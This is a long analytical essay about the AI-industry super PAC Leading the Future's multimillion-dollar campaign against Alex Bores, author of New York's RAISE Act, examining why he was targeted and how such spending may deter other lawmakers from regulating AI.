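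Bores does have ties to effective altruism. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised around $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of the movement. A post on its main online forum, titled *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, praised him for spending political capital on AI safety before it was popular. He raised another $364,000 from employees of major AI laboratories. He told Politico that this support made sense: "I think a lot of people in the industry want reasonable regulations."

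The donations show who wanted Bores in Congress, but they are much weaker evidence of why he wrote the bill, which had passed in June, months before this money arrived. Some of the money may have been given in response to Leading the Future, since Bores used the group's 17 November announcement to raise funds the same morning. The quarterly totals do not separate gifts made before that date from those made after it.

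Donations from AI lab employees are awkward for Vlasto because the bill would have regulated their employers. But they are weaker evidence for Bores than he suggested, because employees who give to a candidate known for AI safety are not a random sample of the industry, and some probably belong to the same movement as the first group of donors.

Bores's original bill was an outlier among state laws on frontier AI. Politico said it was widely regarded as the furthest-reaching in the country, New York's governor did not accept its bar on release, and California's law did not include one. Bores was closer to the mainstream among voters. NOTUS cited a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. The question was too general to show support for any particular clause, but the result makes it hard to present concern about AI safety as a fringe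 view.

### Supporting the law and opposing its author

Two weeks after Bores lost the primary, Vlasto denied that Leading the Future was against state laws, citing its support for the RAISE Act. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes the apparent contradiction to the change in the bill's text. The group supported the law as signed, but had spent about $8 million against Bores "in large part because of his push for a more aggressive RAISE Act". This explanation is the reporter's, and the article does not quote Vlasto giving it.

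It fits the November statement in one respect, because Moffatt and Vlasto were then attacking the stronger bill, the only version that existed. A group worried about conflicting state rules and the release bar could honestly change its mind once Hochul had aligned the bill with California's law and removed the bar. It could also consistently accept a state law while asking Congress for a national one.

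The rest of the statement is hard to reconcile with the group's later position. Moffatt and Vlasto had condemned a type of law, and the signed act is still a state law, with its own regulator, registration, fees and a reporting deadline much shorter than California's. If publishing safety plans and reporting incidents helped China, the signed act would help China too. The signed act is weaker on security in one important way, because developers no longer have to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. A group mainly concerned with national security would have reason to prefer the original bill on this point. The later position makes most sense if the group mainly objected all along to the release bar, the size of the penalties and the differences from California's law, and used the language about China and foreign influence to make a regulatory dispute sound more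 urgent.

The timing of the spending is also a problem for the group's stated reasons. Bloomberg Government put the total against Bores at $1.1 million on 19 February 2026, two months after Hochul signed the bill, and Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) put it at more than $2.4 million in April. The group therefore spent more than four-fifths of the eventual $8 million after the stronger bill was dead. It had pledged $10 million earlier, while the text could still change, but it did not have to keep spending once it had a law it could support.

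Leading the Future may have been looking ahead to Congress. Bores had resisted the changes to his bill, and when it became law he called it a victory "in what will soon be a national fight", as Axios reported. He wanted further rules on AI development, and he could argue that one knowledgeable member could get bills introduced that nobody else would write. Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios in April that they judged candidates by their commitment to a national framework. Bores might have passed on that measure alone, since he had told CNBC that he "strongly" agreed the country should eventually have a federal standard. But he disagreed with the group about what the standard should contain and whether states should have to wait for it, and as a member of the House he would have had a vote on both questions.

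Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy organisation with some funding from AI sceptics, offered another explanation. He told Politico that Leading the Future's real aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Billen opposed the group and was inferring its motive. But his account, like the one about Congress, can explain why the spending continued after December, which an objection to the RAISE Act's original text cannot.

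## Why Bores and not another author of an AI safety law

Leading the Future's stated reasons for opposing Bores also applied to at least three other politicians. Andrew Gounardes was the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, and Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco, wrote SB 53. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Bores's rival Micah Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

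Two trackers that compile FEC filings show Bores as the only candidate the group opposed. Transformer's *Think Big*, updated on 1 December 2026, lists 17 candidates on whom the group's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent money. The affiliate supported the other 16, and Bores accounted for 43 per cent of its spending. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* covers the whole network, which spent money in 50 races. A third tracker, by the pro-regulation group Guardrails Alliance, also lists $40,000 spent against Briscoe Cain, a candidate in Texas. Even if that entry is right, Bores was the only candidate the network made a serious effort to defeat.

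| | Role in the law | Office sought in 2026 | Leading the Future's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Wrote the RAISE Act and sponsored it in the Assembly | US House, NY-12 | $8.16 million against him |
| Andrew Gounardes | Sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate | No federal office; his State Senate seat was up for election | None in federal filings, which would not cover a state race |
| Micah Lasher | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | US House, NY-12 | None for or against him |
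| Scott Wiener | Wrote SB 53 | US House, California's 11th district | None for or against him |

These figures exclude any issue advertising by the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to report such ads to the FEC if they do not call for a vote. Leading the Future does not appear to have explained publicly why it did not target the other three, so most of the explanations below are inferences from the record.

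### Gounardes was not running for Congress

Gounardes had criticized the industry more harshly than Bores had. In the Politico article that INR Forum reposted, he said of technology lobbyists, "They will lie through their teeth". Bores was more willing to work with AI companies, and a start-up founder close to him recalled warning him that "these are not your friends". If Leading the Future had wanted only to punish the legislator most hostile to the industry, Gounardes would have been the better target.

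The most likely reason Leading the Future passed over Gounardes is that he was not running for Congress, which would decide on preemption. This is an inference, but it fits the group's main goal. Beating him would have removed one vote from a legislature that had passed the RAISE Act by wide margins.

WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report, says the network funded a PAC backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The network was therefore willing to get involved in at least one state race, though a governor has far more power over a bill than one state senator.

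### Lasher had supported the bill but did not lead on it

Lasher's candidacy is hard to reconcile with the group's stated reasons for targeting Bores. Lasher had also put his name to the bill that the group said helped China, and he was competing for the same seat. Defeating Bores could easily send another supporter of the RAISE Act to Congress, as it did.

The obvious difference is that Bores had led the work on the bill and was campaigning on AI. If that is why Leading the Future chose him, it cared more about who would lead on AI regulation than about how the next member for NY-12 would vote. Nobody at the group has publicly drawn this distinction. CNBC's reporter came closest, attributing the spending to Bores's push for a more aggressive law.

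Leading the Future also had a practical reason not to target Lasher. He had Nadler's endorsement and Michael Bloomberg's money, and a campaign against both assemblymen would have cost more and might not have helped either of the group's aims.

Leading the Future had no obvious ally to promote instead. Jack Schlossberg also attacked Bores's AI proposals, but for a different reason than the industry did. In the June debate he called them "a dream come true" for technology companies because he thought they gave the companies too much control, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*.

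### Wiener was a much harder target

Scott Wiener had a longer record on AI safety than Bores. In 2024 he wrote SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Like the original RAISE Act, it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies' serious involvement in US elections began with the fight over that bill. Wiener then wrote SB 53. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) calls it the country's first major state AI safety law.

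Wiener, like Bores, was also seeking an open seat in a heavily Democratic district when Leading the Future named Bores. Nancy Pelosi had announced her retirement earlier in November 2025, and Wiener was already running for her seat (Mission Local, 2025). The open seats help explain why the group might prefer either man to a sitting member of Congress, but not why it preferred Bores to Wiener.

The "doomer" charge can't explain the choice of Bores either. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that Vlasto, within days of the announcement, was accusing Bores of doing the bidding of effective altruists. Bores answered that Vlasto's group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". But Wiener had much the same supporters. Public First's nonprofit arm gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a super PAC backing him, according to Transformer's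 *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Most of that money seems to have arrived late in the race, since *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported it in October.

The differences that matter between Wiener and Bores are the status of their laws and of their races. SB 53 had become law seven weeks before the group named Bores, so attacking Wiener could no longer change it. New York's technology companies also wanted Hochul to copy SB 53, so an attack on its author would have looked odd.

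Wiener was also likely to win. NOTUS (2026) reported that he polled far ahead of his rivals, and California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party. Opposing him would probably have meant paying for two campaigns, one before the June primary and one before November. In New York, a single closed primary would decide Bores's race.

For many technology investors, Wiener's opponents were worse. The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026) describes how Wiener opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on companies with highly paid chief executives. His main rivals, Connie Chan and Saikat Chakrabarti, supported both taxes. Chakrabarti also wanted to nationalise struggling AI companies and run them as public utilities. Spending money to defeat Wiener would have helped one of these two.

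Wiener also had old friends in the industry. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had been angry about one of Wiener's AI bills but still gave $25,000 to Abundant Future. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen gave it $100,000, though he favours AI regulation and also paid for advertisements supporting Bores. Citation Needed counts another $34,700 that five companies or their executives, including Meta and OpenAI, gave directly to Wiener.

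Abundant Future spent about $4.9 million on the San Francisco race, all of it to help Wiener or hurt his opponents. Leading the Future spent nothing there, but elsewhere in California it spent about $600,000 supporting Democrat Jimmy Panetta and $400,000 supporting Republican Jay Obernolte. It evidently had the means to enter Wiener's race and chose not to. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) projected that Wiener had won the November election.

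### The race in Manhattan made Bores convenient

Bores looked beatable. Nine days after the announcement, Weigel wrote that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", and Bores had won his first Assembly primary, in 2022, by fewer than 500 votes. An anonymous person familiar with AI campaign spending told Politico that the odds favoured Leading the Future because it could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". Against that many candidates, Bores would probably have lost even if the group had not opposed him.

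That is the best explanation for why Leading the Future chose Bores over Wiener, but a likely loser was a good choice only if the group also wanted people to notice that it had opposed him. If it had only wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, saying nothing and letting a little-known candidate lose would have been cheaper. Naming him gave him free publicity. The same day, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, issued a press release applauding him for becoming the first target.

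The visibility of Bores's district, NY-12, is a reason to pick him over a state legislator running in, say, rural Ohio, but much less reason to pick him over Wiener. Politico's reporter, not the group, called NY-12 one of the most visible districts in the country because so many journalists and prominent people live there. The San Francisco seat Wiener sought, formerly Pelosi's, was also prominent, and several of the largest AI companies are based in the city.

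Vlasto's career is a weaker explanation. He signed the report that Think Big filed on its spending against Bores in February, FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and he knew New York's Democratic politicians and press from working for Senator Schumer and Governor Cuomo. That experience probably made the campaign against Bores easier to run. It may also have shaped the choice of advertisements, since Vlasto told Politico that Bores's years at Palantir would be "a potent issue" with Democratic voters. No report says that the group chose Bores because of it. New York was only one of the group's four starting states, and Vlasto's co-director came from national Republican politics.

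### What Bores might have done in Congress

Bores said AI investors feared a regulator who understood their business. Of all the explanations, this one fits him best and the other three lawmakers worst, since none of them had a comparable technical background.

His plans would have given the industry reason to worry. He told The Cornell Daily Sun (2025) that he wanted a national law like the RAISE Act and would "massively fund and expand" the federal AI safety body set up under President Biden. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that in February he published a federal plan calling for independent safety testing of powerful models, which would have revived the outside review he had cut from the RAISE Act. He also proposed to tax large AI companies and distribute the money as an "AI dividend". Both reports came after the announcement, so they cannot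 have caused it, but a group that had followed his work in Albany could have guessed the direction of his plans.

Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that "one fairly junior congressperson" was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI legislation in the next couple of years. Pho raised the same doubt about Wiener after his election.

White is probably right about votes, since one vote in 435 rarely decides anything. But she may have underrated the influence of the few members who write bills on a technical subject. Obernolte, whom the network supported, co-wrote the draft federal framework published in June 2026. He was an established member of the majority party, though, and Bores would have started with much less influence. This explanation also doesn't show why the network chose Bores over Wiener, who had already written two major AI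 bills and looked far more likely to reach Congress.

### The calendar in late 2025

The announcement came while Hochul, Congress and the White House were all deciding what to do about state AI laws.

In July, Weigel recounts, every Democratic senator and all but one Republican voted against a ban on state AI regulation. By late November there was a new push for the ban in Congress, and Republicans were openly divided over it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, for one, argued that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws.

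| 2025 | State laws | Congress and the White House | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | The Senate rejects the moratorium on state AI laws | |
| August | | | Launches |
| September | California enacts SB 53 | | |
| Week of 17 November | The RAISE Act awaits Hochul's decision | Trump calls for a single federal standard; a draft order against state laws circulates | Names Bores as its first target |
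| Late November | | Republicans split over reviving the ban | Its nonprofit arm starts advertising to policymakers |
| Week of 8 December | Hochul sends the sponsors her rewrite | Trump issues the order | Releases its first advertisement against Bores |
| Later in December | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with agreed changes | Congress finishes the defence bill without preemption | |

In its statement, the group called Bores's bill "a clear example" of the patchwork it wanted Congress to prevent. The RAISE Act suited that argument because it was stricter than SB 53 and not yet law. A few days after Vlasto spoke to Weigel, the network's nonprofit arm began running advertisements urging lawmakers to pass AI standards that would help American companies win.

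There is little evidence that the group timed the announcement to help the push for preemption. Nothing indicates that it coordinated with the White House, and Congress returned to preemption so often that an announcement in many other months would also have coincided with some stage of the fight.

The governor's deadline is a more specific match for the date, because an attack could still affect the bill in November but not in January. A simpler explanation is that Nadler announced his retirement in September and Bores entered the race in October, so the group could not have named him as a congressional candidate much earlier.

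Ron Conway's $500,000 donation fits either account. He had opposed the bill for months before he gave the money, which Citation Needed dates to 21 October and Transformer lists as a gift to Think Big itself. Conway may have had New York in mind, but Think Big was preparing for Democratic primaries in several states, and the filings don't link his gift to any one of them.

The group spent very little on advertising against Bores while these decisions were pending. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) shows that Think Big made $118,350 in independent expenditures in all of 2025, less than 2 per cent of what it eventually spent against him. A budget that small, more than six months before the primary, could not have reached many Manhattan voters. If the campaign influenced Hochul or anyone in Congress that autumn, it did so mainly by promising to spend millions later.

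## How opposing one candidate can warn other lawmakers

Billen's theory, that Leading the Future opposed Bores to frighten other legislators, needs a mechanism. A state representative in Vermont will never face Manhattan's voters and may never see an advertisement about Bores. The campaign against him could change what that person does only through a chain of four steps:

1. A lawmaker writes a bill. Other people have to know whose bill it is, which is easier when one member has led the work and talks about it in public.
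2. A funder punishes that lawmaker. The funder needs money and an election to spend it on, and lawmakers elsewhere have to hear about it.
3. Other lawmakers connect the punishment to the bill. Attack ads often concern something else, so the funder, the press or the target has to explain the reason.
4. Those lawmakers revise what a similar bill might cost them. They have to believe that the funder would treat them the same way, that the attack would hurt, and that they can avoid it by leaving the bill alone.

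A lawmaker can roughly estimate a bill's political risk by multiplying the chance of an attack by the damage it would do. Lawmakers who think this risk outweighs the bill's benefits will drop the bill or weaken it. The funder does not strictly have to win the first race, because an expensive and unpleasant campaign can also raise other lawmakers' estimates of the damage, though the candidate's defeat would be a clearer example.

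Lawmakers also need some idea of which bills are safe. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, was vague about this, telling Wright that it depended on "how doomer" a politician was and how restrictive the policies were. Such vagueness can discourage mild bills as well as strict ones, but it can also give lawmakers no reason to hold back if they think nothing they do will protect them. The group did not attack Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which suggested that only the lead author was in danger. That could still be an effective warning, since no bill gets far without someone to lead it.

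### The cryptocurrency precedent

The cryptocurrency industry had tried this approach in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Fairshake reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's toughest critics. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) describes a video attacking her fundraising, and Fairshake accused her of taking money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies. It did not campaign on cryptocurrency. Porter lost the March primary and blamed billionaires. Fortune (2024) reported that a crypto super PAC's spokesperson thanked her in response for the credit.

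The industry then used her defeat to pressure other lawmakers. Ten days after the primary, Bloomberg News' *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024) quoted Kristin Smith, head of the Blockchain Association trade group, as saying that teaming up with Warren "is going to make your election much more difficult". Smith's group was watching Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. She said that what he would do about cryptocurrency for the rest of the year was an open question, which left him time to change course. Josh Vlasto, then Fairshake's spokesman, said the super PAC might next enter Senate races in Michigan, Maryland and Montana.

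Brown lost his seat that November after 32 years in Congress. According to NOTUS, the industry spent more than $130 million on the general elections through super PACs and helped replace him with Bernie Moreno, a supporter of cryptocurrency. It also backed two Democrats who won Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, and both later voted for major cryptocurrency legislation. By early 2026 Congress was moving quickly on a second bill that the industry wanted.

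Billen told Politico Magazine that the crypto campaigns had "kind of scared all Democrats into submission". Congress did become friendlier to the industry, but fear is only one possible reason. Moreno had replaced Brown, and the industry had helped Slotkin and Gallego, not threatened them. It is also unclear how much the money contributed to Brown's and Porter's losses. Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump won comfortably, and Porter faced Adam Schiff, who won the seat.

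Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman and critic of cryptocurrency, thought the industry's effect on elections was probably overstated. He told Bloomberg News that whether the spending was decisive "may be less significant than a shot across the bow" of the about 430 members whose races the industry had left alone. Dennis Kelleher, who runs Better Markets, a group that favours stronger financial regulation, predicted that the industry would claim influence wherever it had spent any money. If other politicians believed such claims, the spending could serve as a warning even where it had changed few votes.

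### The early announcement

On the day Leading the Future named Bores, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the group was copying Fairshake and pointed to Vlasto's role in both. The advocacy group overstated how partisan the model was by describing Fairshake's spending as attacks on Democrats and leaving out the Democrats the crypto industry had supported. But the comparison was fair, and the $10 million Leading the Future later pledged was about as much as Fairshake spent against Porter.

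Fairshake began its campaign against Porter about three weeks before her primary, while Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November, seven months before his. The early announcement gave Bores time to raise money. It also reached other lawmakers as they were deciding which bills to introduce, since most state legislatures begin their sessions in January. There is no evidence that the group chose November for this reason.

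The best evidence that Leading the Future meant to warn others is its own November statement. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes a promise to "aggressively oppose" politicians in any state whom the group accused of playing games with America's lead in AI. The group was openly threatening people other than Bores, so the warning was not just its opponents' interpretation. The statement does not prove that a warning was the campaign's main purpose, because a group can want both to beat a candidate and to frighten others.

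Bores helped to spread the warning. In June 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported his complaint that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, and said he had quickly become "a nationally recognized cautionary tale". Bores predicted "a chilling effect" in every statehouse and congressional office if the attack ads succeeded. This was a good argument for donating to him, but every lawmaker who heard it also learned why the group had attacked him, which the third step requires. Bores was betting that he would win and that his victory would show other politicians they could survive similar attacks.

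### A first ad about the bill, a second about Palantir

Before any advertisements appeared, Bores told Politico Magazine he was sure the group would not "come after me on AI", because he thought it was in the wrong. He expected it to attack him on subjects that voters cared about more. The first advertisement did attack him on AI, but the second used one of those other subjects.

In December, Think Big released the first ad, a 42-second video that attacked the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and superimposed Bores's face on the state capitol. The group spent nearly $120,000 airing it, according to City & State. Six weeks later, it released a 30-second ad about Palantir, whose narrator said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist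 letter accusing it of making false statements. The PAC, which had by then reported spending $326,000 on the Palantir ad, did not back down. At the start of February, Leading the Future posted another video, about Palantir employees who had donated to Bores.

Billen thought the group had ordered its first two ads deliberately. According to a Politico Magazine article reposted by INR Forum, he believed the first ad was meant to show every politician watching that regulating AI had angered the group, and the second to show how dangerous that anger could be. He described the message to lawmakers in other states as "this is what we're going to do to you".

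Vlasto said the first advertisement was meant to present Bores as an outlier on AI policy, and the second raised an issue likely to move Democratic primary voters. "When we decide to engage in a race," he said, "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective." He did not mention a warning to other lawmakers when explaining the advertisements.

That is enough to explain the Palantir ad. ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota led the news when it came out, and almost any opponent of Bores would have considered using his old job against him. The RAISE Act ad is harder to explain as an attempt to win votes, because the group was telling Manhattan Democrats that their assemblyman had regulated AI when polls showed growing support for AI regulation, especially among Democrats. It makes more sense as a message to politicians. The intended audience could have been the legislators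 in other states whom Billen had in mind, but the ad would have looked much the same if it had been aimed at Governor Hochul, who was negotiating over the bill that same week.

Whatever the group intended, each of the two ads conveyed a different part of the warning. Other lawmakers would have learned nothing about AI from the Palantir ad alone. Once they knew the group's real complaint, the ad showed them that a funder angry about a technology bill would search a politician's whole career for the most damaging material. Fairshake's attack on Porter's fundraising had shown the same thing.

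### Where "make an example" comes from

Many accounts of the race say that Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of Bores. Bores attributes the phrase to the group's founders. He writes that they "said publicly" they wanted to do this so that no politician would try to put guardrails on AI again, but he doesn't say which founder said it, when or where. The effective altruism forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes campaign material that makes the same claim in almost the same words, also without a source.

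Searches found no original quotation. *The American Prospect* used the phrase in June as its own description of what "artificial intelligence oligarchs" wanted. WYSU reported that Bores said on election night that a handful of oligarchs had "decided to make an example out of this race", but he did not quote anyone either.

The remark by a founding backer that comes closest to describing such a warning is from Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder. In a November CNBC interview that Wright quoted, Lonsdale complained about "crazy populists" and a patchwork of rules that would "break all of this", and said, "we can't let that happen." He was talking about stopping the rules, and the quoted passage does not mention Bores or punishing anyone.

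A founder may have used the phrase somewhere the searches missed. Unless that remark turns up, the phrase is best treated as Bores's summary of the group's intentions. It is a reasonable summary of the November threat to oppose policymakers across the country, but it goes further, because the group had not said it was attacking Bores to teach others a lesson.

### Rewards for allies

Leading the Future also showed politicians what they could gain. It released an ad supporting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas, on the same day as the RAISE Act ad. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the group called the two ads the "opening phase" of its midterm campaign. Politico Magazine put spending on the Gober ad at more than $700,000, about six times what the group spent airing the first ad against Bores.

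Gober had helped Elon Musk set up a super PAC in 2024 and had little record on AI, though he was campaigning on American dominance of the technology. The group's ad called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI, but it included a line about promoting American technology investment in Texas. Vlasto said the group wanted an "initial contrast" with Bores's policy. Voters were unlikely to see that contrast, because the two ads ran in different states and only the one about Bores discussed AI. Politicians and reporters who saw both could compare how the group treated a candidate it supported and one it opposed.

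The group later offered support to state legislators too. By August 2026 it had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). None was in New York, California, Illinois or Ohio, the four states where the group had said it would start. Zac Moffatt, Vlasto's co-director, said the group was "proud to champion legislators who are ready to meet that moment". Jenkins does not say how much money came with the endorsements, so their value to the candidates is unclear. The group was more open about governors' races, where it pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson in Kansas.

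Leading the Future rewarded Democrats as well as Republicans. In May it endorsed three Democrats who favoured AI regulation, and Vlasto told Axios that he wanted a broad coalition of policymakers "at the federal and state level" (*Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*, 2026). Other Democrats could conclude that the group would accept some support for regulation, but they could not tell how much.

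A funder has to pay a reward when a politician earns it, but if a threat makes a politician back down, the funder keeps the money and can threaten someone else with it.

### How far $140 million goes

Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan built a formal model of this second effect in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). They explain that earlier models treated a contribution as a deal between a donor and the candidate who receives the money. In their model, the donor can also threaten to give money to that candidate's opponent.

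An interest group might give the stronger candidate $2,000 for supporting its policy and threaten to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so the group gets as much support as a $12,000 gift would have bought without the threat. Only the $2,000 appears in the records. Chamon and Kaplan offer this as a reason industries appear to gain so much from politics for so little money. The US sugar industry, for example, gained more than $1 billion from government protection in 1998, while its PACs gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

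They tested the model on US House elections from 1984 to 1990. As the model predicts, PACs that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in one race, and they gave mostly to candidates who won easily. This support is indirect because nobody can observe the threats, and PACs could follow some of the same pattern simply to be on good terms with the winner.

In the model, legal limits on contributions weaken threats because a donor cannot credibly threaten to give more than the law allows. Super PACs such as Leading the Future face no limit on what they spend. The model also assumes that candidates believe the threat. Leading the Future was new in 2025 and had never carried out a threat, so it had to give politicians a reason to believe its threats.

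Leading the Future could not have warned other lawmakers through money alone. Jenkins describes it as a $140 million network, which is enough for 14 campaigns like the $10 million one it promised against Bores. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so if the group chose its targets at random, each legislator would have about a 1 in 500 chance of an attack.

The group would not choose its targets at random. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told Politico Magazine that about 20 state legislators who specialise in technology keep in regular contact. If the group aimed all 14 campaigns at those 20 people, each would have a 70 per cent chance of being attacked. State legislative races also usually cost much less than a Manhattan congressional primary, so the same money could fund more campaigns. The table shows three cases, which assume for illustration that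 an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points.

| Whom the group might attack | Cost per campaign | Campaigns it could afford | Chance of an attack | Expected loss in chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 7,000 legislators | $10 million | 14 | 0.2 per cent | 0.04 points |
| Any of 7,000 legislators | $500,000 | 280 | 4 per cent | 0.8 points |
| One of 20 technology specialists | $10 million | 14 | 70 per cent | 14 points |

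The money is the same in every row, but the expected loss in the last row is 350 times that in the first. A legislator's beliefs about how the group chooses its targets therefore matter far more than the size of its budget. A legislator thinking of writing an AI bill could have good reason to worry, even though an ordinary member who votes for one has almost nothing to fear.

Even these figures overstate the group's capacity to attack, because much of the $140 million went to supporting friendly candidates. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the main super PAC had a little over $51 million in hand, enough for five campaigns at $10 million each. If 50 legislators in different states had introduced strict bills that spring, the group could have spent that much opposing only a few of them, but no legislator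 wants to go first.

A funder that wants to warn other lawmakers has to carry out its first threat even when doing so no longer brings a direct gain. After Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, further ads against Bores could not change that law. But if Leading the Future had stopped, other lawmakers would have learned that its pledges were unreliable. It therefore had a reason to continue spending besides any wish to keep Bores out of Congress.

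Spending by a rival group can weaken this threat. Brad Carson, a co-leader of Public First, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would turn up and destroy them for taking an interest in AI policy. A legislator who expects help will expect an attack to do less damage, even if an attack is just as likely.

### Research on outside spending as a threat

To study such threats, Daniel Tokaji and Renata Strause interviewed former members of Congress, candidates, staff and political operatives about outside spending around the 2012 election. In *Fact Finding on the New Soft Money*, Tokaji (2014) reports broad agreement across party lines that politicians worried about attack ads if they defied outside groups. The groups rarely had to say anything. One former member explained that they were too smart to make a direct threat and that "it was implied". In *How Sausage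 Is Made*, Tokaji and Strause later compared this kind of money to "a menacing bulge in one's jacket pocket". Leading the Future was unusual in making its threat openly.

Interviews can show that politicians feel threatened, but they are weaker evidence that politicians change their votes or bills as a result. Blackburn, writing for the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political spending, objected that telling voters about an official's decisions is normal politics. That objection is mostly about whether the practice is wrong, and lawmakers can fear even a legitimate advertisement. He added that members who have just lost a hard race are especially likely to see the practice as a threat, which is a fair warning about relying on former members' accounts.

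Two groups of researchers used *Citizens United* as a natural experiment to look for effects on state policy. The 2010 ruling forced 23 states to end their bans on independent expenditures by companies, so the researchers could compare policy in those states with policy in states that had never had a ban.

In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) found that policy in the affected states moved towards what companies wanted. Top corporate tax rates fell by about 4 per cent relative to what the comparison predicted, and rules on civil lawsuits became friendlier to defendants. Laws on abortion and gun control, which matter little to most companies, did not clearly change. Independent spending was still only about a fifth of what candidates for state office raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies may not need to spend enormous sums as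 long as politicians know that companies could spend more if a bill threatened them. This interpretation is close to the theory about Bores, but the study does not separate fear of future spending from other ways money could have changed policy.

*Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson, 2022) used the same ruling and found no significant effect on state tax rates, tax breaks or revenues. The two results on corporate tax may be closer than they look, because a 4 per cent reduction in a 7 per cent tax rate is less than a third of a percentage point, and Slattery and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than a typical state tax change. They also point out that companies may have had plenty of influence before 2010, in which case lifting the bans would have changed little.

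Neither study closely matches the fight over AI. Corporate tax affects almost every company and draws constant attention, while in 2025 only a handful of developers had a direct stake in laws on frontier models. A threat from one industry might work better on a new and technical subject, where few legislators have fixed views. But it might work worse if voters care about the subject, as Bores believed they did about AI.

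The research closest to legislators' own decisions is *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups*, in which Balles, Matter and Stutzer compared outside spending with U.S. House votes on more than 1,100 bills between 2005 and 2018. They found that the two were linked even after allowing for constituents' preferences and lasting differences between members. The link could arise because money changes votes or because groups reward members who already vote their way. The study counts only money that groups spent, so it would not detect outside money's influence on a member who dropped a bill to avoid an attack.

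## How state lawmakers responded

A legislator's decision not to write a bill doesn't show up in votes or bill trackers, and the legislator has little reason to admit that a threat worked. If the campaign against Bores had deterred every other lawmaker from regulating AI, the public record might look much as it would if none of them had wanted to.

In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report, Katie Harbath, a consultant who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, called the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in whether money could sway elections. There is no control group for testing whether the spending could sway lawmakers, because legislators in every state could hear about Bores at the same time.

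Lawmakers' own statements could show that the warning worked, but no lawmaker appears to have said publicly that they dropped or weakened a bill because of what happened to Bores. If the warning did work, bills on frontier models should have become rarer relative to bills on topics such as deepfakes, because Leading the Future had attacked Bores over a bill on frontier models. The legislators who knew him best should also have been among the first to pull back.

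### Signs of fear

The clearest evidence that the campaign frightened state lawmakers comes from Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative who keeps in touch with some 20 other technology specialists in state legislatures. "A bunch of us are watching Alex's race for sure," she said in the Politico Magazine article that INR Forum reposted. "It's terrifying," she also said. "We're all pretty nervous." The group shares advice on legislative wording and the latest industry arguments from each state capital, so news of the campaign reached the people most likely to write a similar bill.

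She also said the industry's attention had "helped us want to help each other". She did not say that anyone in the group had dropped a bill.

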